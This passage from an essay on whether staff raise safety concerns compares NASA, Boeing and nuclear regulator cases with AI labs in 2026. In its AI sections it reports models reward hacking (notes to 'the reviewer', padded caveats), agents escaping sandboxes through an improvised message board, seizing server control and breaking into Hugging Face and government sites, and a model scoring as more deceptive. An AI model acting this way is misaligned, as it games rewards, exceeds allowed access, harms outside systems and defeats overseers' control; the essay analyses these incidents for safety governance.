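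However, the team's pessimism rested partly on a misunderstanding. Members took the cancellation as a final answer to their own request, when it was partly a response to an earlier one from the Kennedy Space Center. Ham has said that she did not know the team wanted images. If so, asking her directly might have been more likely to succeed than members thought. But she had also told a meeting that no one could do much about damage during the flight. An engineer would have had to persuade her both that the wing might be badly damaged and that knowing this would help. In the decision rule, her doubts about a remedy would make the pictures worth little (a low B) even to a manager who listened carefully.

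On 23 January the team considered adding a slide about the images to its presentation but decided against it. The next morning so many engineers came to the briefing that some stood in the hallway. They stressed how uncertain the analysis was. Their software had been calibrated on pieces of debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager they had briefed, gave Ham's team a short oral summary without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said the analysis showed no threat to the flight. Ham asked for questions, and the engineers present did not object. The official minutes left out the debris strike.

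By 27 January, Rocha and other engineers had told a manager that they agreed with this conclusion, although most still wanted the pictures. So they were not keeping quiet out of fear about a disaster they were certain would happen. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Team members told investigators they had not pressed harder because they would have risked ridicule from peers and managers, according to the board findings reprinted in Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. After the accident, managers said that engineers had a duty to report safety concerns. The board replied that leaders had a duty, perhaps a greater one, to create ways for engineers to do so, and that managers had failed to hear the concerns partly because they had neither asked nor listened. NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but did not independently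 question the analysis.

| Concern | What happened to it | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol engineers' objection, to their own managers | Managers heard it and reversed the advice | Reached the decision-maker and lost |
| The same objection, to NASA's senior shuttle managers | Mulloy and Reinartz did not report it to them | Voiced, not passed up |
| Thiokol engineers' continuing disagreement, at the end of the call | Nobody answered Reinartz's question | Never voiced |
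| Requests for pictures of Columbia's wing | Ham ended them without asking the team why it wanted them | Reached the decision-maker and lost, without its reasons |
| Doubts about the debris analysis | McCormack's summary left most of them out | Voiced, mostly not passed up |
| Rocha's protest at the refusal | He did not send the email | Never voiced |

In both accidents, engineers went silent after seeing an earlier attempt to raise concerns fail. Speaking up again might still have helped, but it would be wrong to describe them as never having tried. Counting only unsent emails and unanswered questions would also miss the managers who stopped a warning from going further.

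Such losses add up quickly. Suppose a concern has to pass through three managers to reach a director. If each manager passes on 80% of what they hear and the director acts on half of what arrives, the director would hear about only 51% of the concerns raised and act on about 26% of them. An engineer whose own manager is receptive might expect far better odds until a few of her concerns are lost higher up the chain.

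### What NASA changed, and what faded

After the accident, NASA gave engineers more ways to disagree. Rocha lists anonymous forms at mission management meetings, an ombudsman, an independent technical authority and a dissent procedure that could end with an appeal to NASA's administrator. The head of engineering at the Johnson Space Center, where Rocha worked, also joined the mission management team. This directly addressed the Debris Assessment Team's difficulty, since its request had come from a department with no representative on the management team.

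By 2011, Rocha thought that managers were inviting dissent less actively than they had just after the accident, and that "today one has to be quite assertive". He also saw the demand to prove a flight unsafe gradually returning. This is one engineer's impression, though he had more reason than most to notice. The formal channels still existed, so a list of NASA's procedures would have shown no decline. Engineers judge whether dissent will work by how managers have recently responded to it, and that can change while the procedures stay the same.

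Rocha advised engineers to take an urgent message to management with a group of informed colleagues rather than alone. He reported that this had worked "beautifully" when NASA assessed the hazards of a possible rescue flight for a later mission. His example suggests that a group's belief in its own efficacy can be justified, because managers find it harder to dismiss several experts as one difficult person. But on Columbia, the whole Debris Assessment Team supported the request for pictures, and the request still failed. Acting as a group probably helps most when the group can reach the person who decides.

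### Boeing

The evidence from Boeing is about whether employees trust the reporting channels, rather than particular warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. Congress ordered an outside review in 2020, when it passed a law to reform certification (Koenig, 2024). A panel of experts from industry and government held more than 250 interviews, used seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of company documents.

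In the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, the expert panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees over safety culture. Interviewees, including employees working on the FAA's behalf, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would ensure open communication and protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the certification unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed in a downturn.

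These doubts seem to be more about fear than about whether reporting would achieve anything. The panel found "hesitation in reporting safety concerns for fear of retaliation", as quoted in 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. It also thought confusion about the company's safety programmes might discourage reports. Procedures and training kept changing, and not all employees understood their part in them. Someone who doesn't know where to send a concern may stay silent even if they aren't afraid and believe managers would act on it.

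The panel's summary does not estimate how many concerns went unreported or what share of reports led to any change. It is good evidence of mistrust among the people interviewed, but it cannot show how justified their mistrust was or how much safety information at Boeing went unreported because of it.

The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA agreed with all of them in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), a statement updated that September, and was tracking the completion of each. The Senate Commerce Committee heard at a hearing on the panel's report that the FAA also expected to finish a rule, required by Congress, setting a standard for how aircraft manufacturers manage safety.

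Boeing said that it had taken important steps but had more to do, and its chief executive urged employees to speak up. However, Boeing could complete a recommendation without restoring employees' trust. Finding out whether employees now expect a better response would require asking them the panel's questions again and comparing their answers with what has happened to people who have reported concerns since.

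### Formal disagreement at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gives its staff two formal procedures for disagreeing with a decision. Both require managers to answer objections in writing.

Non-concurrence applies to decisions that are still in draft. Several employees normally have to agree to a document, such as a safety evaluation, before a manager signs it. An employee who disagrees can withhold agreement and write down the reasons. Supervisors comment, and the responsible manager must then change the document or explain why they haven't before signing it.

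A differing professional opinion challenges a position the NRC has already adopted. The employee submits the objection in writing, and the NRC appoints a small panel of people who did not take part in the decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places. The panel investigates and recommends a decision to a senior manager, who makes it. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to a higher official.

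These steps work well when someone raises a concern but nobody passes it up to the decision-makers. Mulloy could treat the O-ring dispute as settled and leave it out of his call to Aldrich, whereas a manager who receives a non-concurrence has to record it. The procedures do not guarantee that decision-makers will accept the objection. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion about earthquake risks there. It reached the agency's decision-makers, who rejected it and then rejected his appeal in 2014.

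The share of formal objections that managers uphold is a poor guide to how often disagreement changes a decision. Suppose staff object to 100 drafts, and authors revise 60 of them after a conversation. The other 40 objections become formal, and managers uphold four, or 10%. Disagreement would have changed 64 of the 100 drafts, but an employee who hears only about the formal cases would badly underestimate the value of speaking up. Some formal objections also lead to clearer wording or further analysis without changing the main decision, so counting only wins and losses would misclassify them.

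Some NRC employees have said that using the procedures harmed their appraisals or careers, which is a particular risk when an objection is signed. In the decision rule, a signed objection that managers must answer raises p, but it can also raise c.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

Like the shuttle engineers, the engineer who found the flawed capability test faces a launch date with incomplete evidence, and people above her manager will make the decision. If her manager asks her to prove that the cut-off answers changed the score, she is in the Debris Assessment Team's position, because only the rerun she is asking for could prove it. If the lab has already released three models after tests with the same length limit, colleagues may treat the limit as normal, as NASA did with O-ring damage.

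The comparison with AI labs is weaker on technical standards. Thiokol's engineers could point to 53°F as the lowest temperature in their experience, and the shuttle's design requirements allowed no debris strikes. NASA set these limits aside, but they gave dissenters something definite to cite. AI researchers have fewer agreed measures of how dangerous a model is. California's SB 53 requires large labs to publish their safety frameworks but lets each lab choose its own thresholds. An engineer may therefore have to argue about what counts as unsafe before arguing that a particular model is unsafe.

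Technical staff at an AI lab lack some of the physical evidence that NASA's engineers had. NASA recovered its boosters from the sea, so engineers could see soot and eroded rubber after a flight. Misuse of an AI model may happen far from the lab, where nobody connects it to a particular test. But a lab can rerun a test in ten days and can restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts itself, whereas nobody could call Challenger back after launch. Being able to fix problems later makes a mistake less final, but it also gives managers a plausible reason to refuse a delay.

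Outside oversight also differs among the industries. The NRC can order a nuclear plant to shut down, and the FAA can refuse to approve a Boeing aircraft, so an employee who has given up on her managers may still expect the regulator to act. NASA ran the shuttle and judged for itself whether it was safe to fly. In that respect, an AI lab that tests its own models is closer to the shuttle programme than to a nuclear plant.

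The NRC's procedures are also for the regulator's staff, not plant workers. A lab that copied them would answer each objection in writing, but it would have a commercial interest in the launch. A panel would be more independent if some members worked elsewhere and could see the test logs. Even then, the engineer's estimate of p would depend on whether the panel could delay the launch or only advise the people who had set the date.

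## Which safety concerns can staff change inside an AI lab?

Staff at AI labs seem to have considerable influence over faults in tests and safeguards, but much less over how fast the company develops new models. If they know this, their perceived efficacy may simply reflect their actual influence. An engineer might reasonably report a broken test but keep quiet about her fear that the industry is moving too fast. Her answer to a survey question about whether it was worth raising "safety concerns" would combine her judgements about both.

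Safety concerns inside a lab fall into roughly four kinds, depending on who can act on them. Labs publish little about who makes these decisions, so the entries on who decides are partly inferences from what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about recent incidents.

| Concern | Who decides | What an employee can set in motion | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in a test or safeguard | The team that runs it, or staff on call | A fix, a rerun or a halt to one test | Anthropic threw away three days of training |
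| The timing of a launch | Senior leaders, advised by safety staff | A bad test result, or advice to wait | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| A breach of the lab's safety framework | Senior leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A claim that the lab has broken its own written rule | Outside experts said OpenAI might have crossed one of its limits |
| The company's pace or strategy | The chief executive and board, under pressure from rivals, investors and governments | A joint appeal | Employees of several labs called for slower development |

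### Faults in tests and safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version and changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this.

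In April, Anthropic imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Staff had been producing new ones faster than the company could check them. During the freeze, they flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and fixed them before reinstating them. The security team also led a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, and about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to work on security, reliability and privacy.

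Anthropic made these expensive decisions on technical grounds, before it knew of any serious incident. But it published this account at the end of August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful. It also did not identify who first raised each problem, and the same finding may get a very different response when it comes from a junior engineer rather than a head of department.

Colleagues can also block a warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitoring software's flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training too long. The person most likely to turn down the engineer who found the flawed capability test is another engineer with a long queue of flags to check, though she may think of management as the obstacle.

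### What led to the training pauses

OpenAI staff saw signs of a much worse fault more than six weeks before it led to a break-in. In July 2026, the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Agents got out through a server that supplied software packages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

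OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report show how many chances staff had to stop the incident.

| Date | What staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on the package server, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said what the team did |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using the message board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
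| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | Staff rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to the break-in a day later |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Responders had come across the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know about it or understand what it meant. This resembles the Challenger case, in which people below the decision-makers knew something important that the decision-makers did not.

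It is harder to say whether perceived efficacy played a part. The team that saw the activity in May may have reported it and got no answer, kept quiet because it expected no answer, or regarded the activity as another oddity in a training run. On 27 June, responders investigated, but the on-call staff misjudged the danger. Greater confidence in speaking up would not have helped them, because they didn't think they had much to report. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report uses the weaker "could have".

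OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It did not mention warnings from staff.

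Anthropic's pause followed incidents too. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during tests, because someone had left internet access open in an outside contractor's test environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic described a narrower pause, in which it stopped hacking tests of unreleased models for a time and the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

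A competitor's disclosure led Anthropic to look for these incidents. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that it began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then, he wrote, the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic did not cite a staff warning as a reason for its pause. But Casar complained that it had not fully answered whether anyone, inside or outside the company, had warned it of the risk. The fact that Anthropic mentioned no warning is therefore weak evidence that nobody gave one.

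OpenAI halted training again in late September. Two reports trace the halt to something a model had done, but they cite different incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

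Staff may still have affected how the companies responded. An incident doesn't determine whether a lab pauses for two days or two weeks, so somebody inside had to argue for one or the other. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading labs signed a statement calling for slower development. OpenAI's August announcement used the word "pacing", which, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of its safety researchers had coined. Employees evidently supplied some of the language, but neither company has said whether they influenced the decision.

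The incident has probably made some warnings more effective. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its monitoring software pages the responsible teams about the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The people who want to carry on therefore have the burden of proof, which Columbia's engineers had when they raised concerns.

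That deadline applies to alerts from software. The technical report says only that staff will assess and escalate problems spotted by an employee "appropriately". The cut-off answers might get a faster response if a monitor noticed them than if the engineer did.

### Launch dates

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by NPR, says the company acted on concerns "voiced by its researchers". That story describes a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers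 intend (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more likely than earlier models to be deceptive and to exceed its instructions.

This is the closest documented case to the engineer's own, because results from inside the lab stopped a launch that was already scheduled. However, the only person the company put forward was a head of department. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to look careful, so the same results might have had less effect at another time. It had paused training days before, and the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

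They might also have counted for less if they had been harder to measure. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). Its safety staff knew about the problem, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, worked on finding its cause (Korbak et al.). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the stronger protections the company added against harmful hacking. This shows that a known weakness in oversight need not stop a release, though it doesn't prove that staff objected to the launch and were overruled.

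The engineer's concern falls between these cases because she has a good score that may be wrong. She would need a ten-day rerun to turn her doubt into the kind of result that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Her best chance of moving the launch may therefore be to ask for the rerun first and argue about the date only once she has the result.

### When the lab's own rules are at stake

A written rule can give a junior employee unusual influence. If the company's safety framework requires a halt once a model reaches a certain level of capability, she only has to show that the model has reached it. She doesn't have to persuade anyone that the danger justifies a delay, because the company has already agreed that it does. California's SB 53 strengthens such rules somewhat by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

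At OpenAI, such a claim would normally go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal safety leaders. The group oversees the framework, judges whether safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. An employee can therefore trigger a review, but the leaders who receive the group's advice are also responsible for revenue and launch dates.

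The best-known recent claim of this kind came from outside the lab. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported experts' view that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might have entered a risk category in which OpenAI's policies called for a temporary halt. OpenAI paused some training but did not describe the pause as the result of a breach. It said that Astra, the model it thought might have reached the critical level, had played no part in the break-in. When a lab decides for itself which level each model has reached, an employee who understands the rule correctly can still fail to convince the lab that it applies.

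The lab can also change the rule. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safety controls. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without that requirement, as Firstpost reported. The company now promises to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while others pressed on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe".

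Suppose the engineer works at Anthropic and the rerun shows that the new model is more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. Under the old policy, her managers would have had to dispute her finding or stop training, whereas now they can accept it and keep training while they work on better safeguards. She can still object that a published evaluation is wrong, so the revision may hardly affect her chance of getting the test corrected, but it does change what the company must do in response to the corrected result.

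Employees may have lost less leverage than it seems. A company that removes a promise when keeping it looks too burdensome might also have found a way around it had it stayed in place. If so, employees who relied on the old clause were overestimating p, the chance that speaking up would change the outcome. Anthropic also paused some training that summer without any clause requiring it to. Still, breaking a written promise is more embarrassing than declining to pause without one, and employees could have used that embarrassment. They have also seen that management can rewrite a commitment. Anyone who takes that as typical may expect less from the other commitments too, including those Anthropic still keeps.

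### Managers who do not ask

The person who hears a concern often has little more power than the person raising it. Sherf, Tangirala and Venkataramani (2019), in *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees*, found that managers with little control over their own work were less likely to ask staff for ideas and concerns. They pointed to two obstacles: too little power to act on what staff say, and pressure to focus on the short term.

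If a team manager at an AI lab can't move a launch date that is a week away, asking his team for doubts will mostly give him a list of problems he can't solve. An engineer on the team may take his silence to mean that the lab doesn't want to know, when it reflects only his own position. Training him to listen better would not do much for either of them, but letting him order a ten-day rerun on his own authority would give him a reason to ask.

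Other managers avoid criticism because they feel insecure. In a field study reported in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014), managers who doubted their ability to meet the demands of their role asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less. In an experiment in the same paper, people whom the researchers had made to feel less capable as managers became more defensive, and so they thought less of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to act on the suggestion.

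If this holds in AI labs, expertise could put the person raising a concern at a disadvantage. A manager who understands the capability test less well than the engineer may take her finding as criticism of himself. She could make the finding less threatening by going through the logs with him privately before the launch meeting, though that takes time and gives him a chance to suppress it.

Managers' responses also depend on the content of the concern. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared voice that challenges the way things are done with voice that supports it. Managers rated employees who challenged as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas, partly because they saw them as more threatening and less loyal. "The length limit is cutting off answers and I can fix it" is fairly supportive. "We should not launch next week" is a challenge, and "We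 should not be building this" is a much bigger one, even if all three are based on the same logs.

A manager who hears a concern about pace therefore has no power to act on it, and is likely to think less of the person who raised it. None of these researchers studied AI labs, where some managers joined because they share their staff's worries about the technology. Such a manager may welcome the concern and agree with it fully, but still cannot change the schedule.

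### Can a lab slow down alone?

Staff can expect little from raising concerns about the pace of AI development, mainly because of competition. A chief executive may agree with an engineer that the industry is moving dangerously fast and still refuse to stop. If one lab stops, rivals may carry on, customers and researchers may join them, and the more careful lab may lose its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause for the same reason.

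This limits p however well the chief executive listens. If she has a 30% chance of convincing him, and he then has a 5% chance of slowing down alone, her p is 1.5%. Even if she were certain to convince him, her p would be only 5%. With the faulty test, her p would be 40% if she had a 50% chance of convincing her manager and a convinced manager had an 80% chance of ordering the rerun.

The argument also questions whether a pause would do any good. In the decision rule, that is a claim about B, the value of the change, which depends on how rivals would react. Suppose a careful lab's next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 4% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6%. A pause that cut the careful lab's risk to 1% would lower the total to about 5% if the rival carried on as before. If the rival used the pause to rush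 and its risk rose to 6%, the total would rise to about 7%. The argument therefore has to show that a pause would make rivals behave worse, or give more influence to people who would use it badly, and not just that rivals would keep going.

Critics of the argument reply that competition leaves leaders with choices. The events of 2026 give them some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some competitive disadvantage. Each slowed part of its work without an agreement to do so together, while, as Fortune noted, both were reportedly preparing to go public at trillion-dollar valuations. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

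But these concessions were limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that neither company was stopping, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later. The pauses lasted weeks, covered only some of the work and came after incidents that were already public or soon would be. They are good evidence that a leader can stop to repair a specific danger, but much weaker evidence about whether one would give up a lead for a year because staff were worried about where the technology was heading.

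One lab's conduct can also change what its rivals do. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents it had missed for months. This is evidence against treating rivals' behaviour as fixed, although it shows candour about a failure spreading between labs, not a slower pace.

Leaders can also work for rules that would bind everyone. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, and has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the field. According to Condon, the heads of both companies have called for a slowdown, while Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes". Jackson argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Anyone who thinks competition prevents a lab from slowing down alone has a strong reason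 to agree.

An employee worried about the pace of development could therefore stop short of asking for a halt and ask the company to promise publicly that it will pause if named rivals do the same, and to let outsiders check that it has. The company would not have to pause unless those rivals did, so her chief executive would find it hard to blame competition for refusing to make the promise.

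## What do resignations and dismissals at AI labs show?

Some researchers who publicly left AI labs had first argued with management and lost, which is consistent with low perceived efficacy driving people out. But most objected to the company's priorities, culture or pace, which staff can rarely change, and none is known to have left over a specific fault like a broken test. Their cases are better evidence about why people leave than about why they keep quiet.

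### Arguing before leaving, and going quiet before leaving

*When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) found that the link between speaking up and leaving in restaurants depended on the managers. Where managers were unable or unwilling to make changes, restaurants whose staff spoke up more tended to lose more of them. An employee who raises a problem finds out how management responds, and a bad response gives her a reason to leave that she wouldn't have had if she'd kept quiet.

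The restaurant managers in *Quitting before leaving* went quiet before they left, which Burris, Detert and Chiaburu attribute to psychological detachment. An employee who leaves this way may have noticed the same problems as her colleagues, but her resignation doesn't reveal them.

People who resign publicly over safety have mostly tried to raise concerns inside the lab and failed. Those who kept quiet because they expected speaking up to achieve nothing rarely explain themselves to the press when they leave. Suppose two engineers notice that a capability test cut off the model's long answers. One writes three memos, gets no useful reply and resigns with an essay in a newspaper. The other has already accepted a job elsewhere, doesn't mention the test and leaves with a friendly farewell message. Only the first resignation looks like evidence about safety concerns, even though the second engineer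 is the one who never warned the lab.

### Eight departures

The table covers eight of the best-known departures from AI companies. A dash marks a gap in the accounts cited below.

| Who left | Concern | Raised inside first? | Response | Reason for leaving | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Freedom to publish research on AI's risks | Yes | Executives blocked publication | Disputed: dismissal or resignation | Google restructured its AI ethics work |
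| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Low priority of safety | Yes | No agreement with leaders | Disagreement over priorities | OpenAI dissolved his team |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI unready for the AI it was building | Yes | — | Loss of trust in the company | OpenAI dropped its exit terms |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security | Yes, by his account | A warning, by his account | Dismissal, reportedly for leaking | — |
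| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Gap between values and actions | — | — | Difficulty of acting on values | — |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising that could manipulate users | — | — | Reservations about advertising | — |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Race to superintelligence | — | Anthropic defended its safeguards | Irresponsible conduct by labs | — |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Culture of rushed releases | — | — | Too little caution | — |

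Four of the eight raised their concern inside first. It is unknown whether the other four did, so the share is between half and all. Whether people tried inside first matters most for perceived efficacy, because someone who tried and failed has learned from experience that speaking up doesn't work, while someone who never tried may have misjudged her chances. All four unknown cases are from 2026, so the recent wave of resignations is particularly hard to interpret.

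Leike's departure fits the restaurant finding best. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. When he left, Leike wrote in a post quoted by Lawfare that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that he had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point".

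If Leike's account is right, a head of department backed by a public promise could not get what his team needed. A junior engineer who read his post had good reason to expect less from a memo, at least on a matter that used scarce computing power. His experience is weaker evidence about requests that need few resources, such as removing a length limit from a test, because they don't compete with anyone's product.

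Leike's departure also made it harder for those who stayed to influence the company. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. It dissolved the AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything a human can.) It dissolved the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The remaining staff lost a manager whose job was to argue for their work. This pattern fits Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice, though a leader may also leave because they know the company plans to close their team.

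Gebru's case is the oldest. She co-led a team on AI ethics at Google and wanted to publish research on the risks of AI. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, her manager approved the work, but executives above him blocked it and Google pushed her out. Google said that she had offered to resign unless it met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation.

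In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been reprimanded for warning the board about weak security, and that the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. OpenAI has denied that the warning led to his dismissal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that the details of the firing came from Aschenbrenner himself.

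Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. According to *The Safety Exodus*, an unsigned article, he wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He may have fought particular decisions and lost, or he may have grown uneasy without ever contesting one. Hitzig's objection was more specific. In a *New York Times* essay quoted in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, she expressed "deep reservations" about OpenAI's plan for advertising in ChatGPT and its "potential for manipulating users". She had helped shape pricing and early safety policies, so she was closer to such decisions than most researchers.

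Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 releases of frontier models, according to a Chinese article by ifanr about his resignation. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of its failures were growing (reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He told Simon in an interview that the "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

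Robinson probably had as much influence over the written rules as any employee, yet he thought that rules and new laws would not be enough to solve the problem. He may well have had high perceived efficacy in drafting a policy and very little over how fast people worked around it. He also called his former colleagues smart and hardworking people who try to make good choices. People rarely describe managers who refuse to listen that way, which suggests that better listening alone would not have kept him.

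### How OpenAI's exit terms changed

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that his worries about the company's culture began before November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Three board members concerned with AGI safety lost their seats during these events. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what those employees could publish.

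OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which by AIWI's account put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. He first described his decision publicly on the forum LessWrong.

Vox reported the terms in May 2024, including a ban on revealing that the agreement existed. Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity. Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise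 not to criticise the company, except where the promise bound both sides.

By early June, according to Platformer, OpenAI had said it was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements. AIWI cites a LessWrong post that counted more than 500 former employees under the old terms and only five who had publicly confirmed their release. Former employees who are released have no need to announce it, so the small number of confirmations doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

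Kokotajlo's case is the clearest example of an employee's stand leading to change at a frontier lab, but the change also required a newspaper-style investigation. Kokotajlo could not have counted on achieving that outcome alone. In the decision rule, his expected cost c was enormous, and D, the worth of acting regardless of the result, was probably large for him. The reversal doesn't show that he expected to win.

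OpenAI also gave up very little by dropping the clause. Doing so didn't delay any models or use any computing power, and keeping the clause would have embarrassed the company whenever it tried to hire. The reversal is therefore good evidence that publicity can change employment terms, but weak evidence that it can change a launch.

The reversal also complicates comparisons over time. Once OpenAI stopped threatening departing employees' equity, they could criticise the company at much less financial risk. If more former employees have publicly explained why they left since then, they may have less faith in management than earlier leavers did, or they may just be freer to talk. Kokotajlo later helped organise the Right to Warn letter, whose signatories asked for that freedom more generally.

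### Coxon left, and two colleagues agreed and stayed

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X in September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

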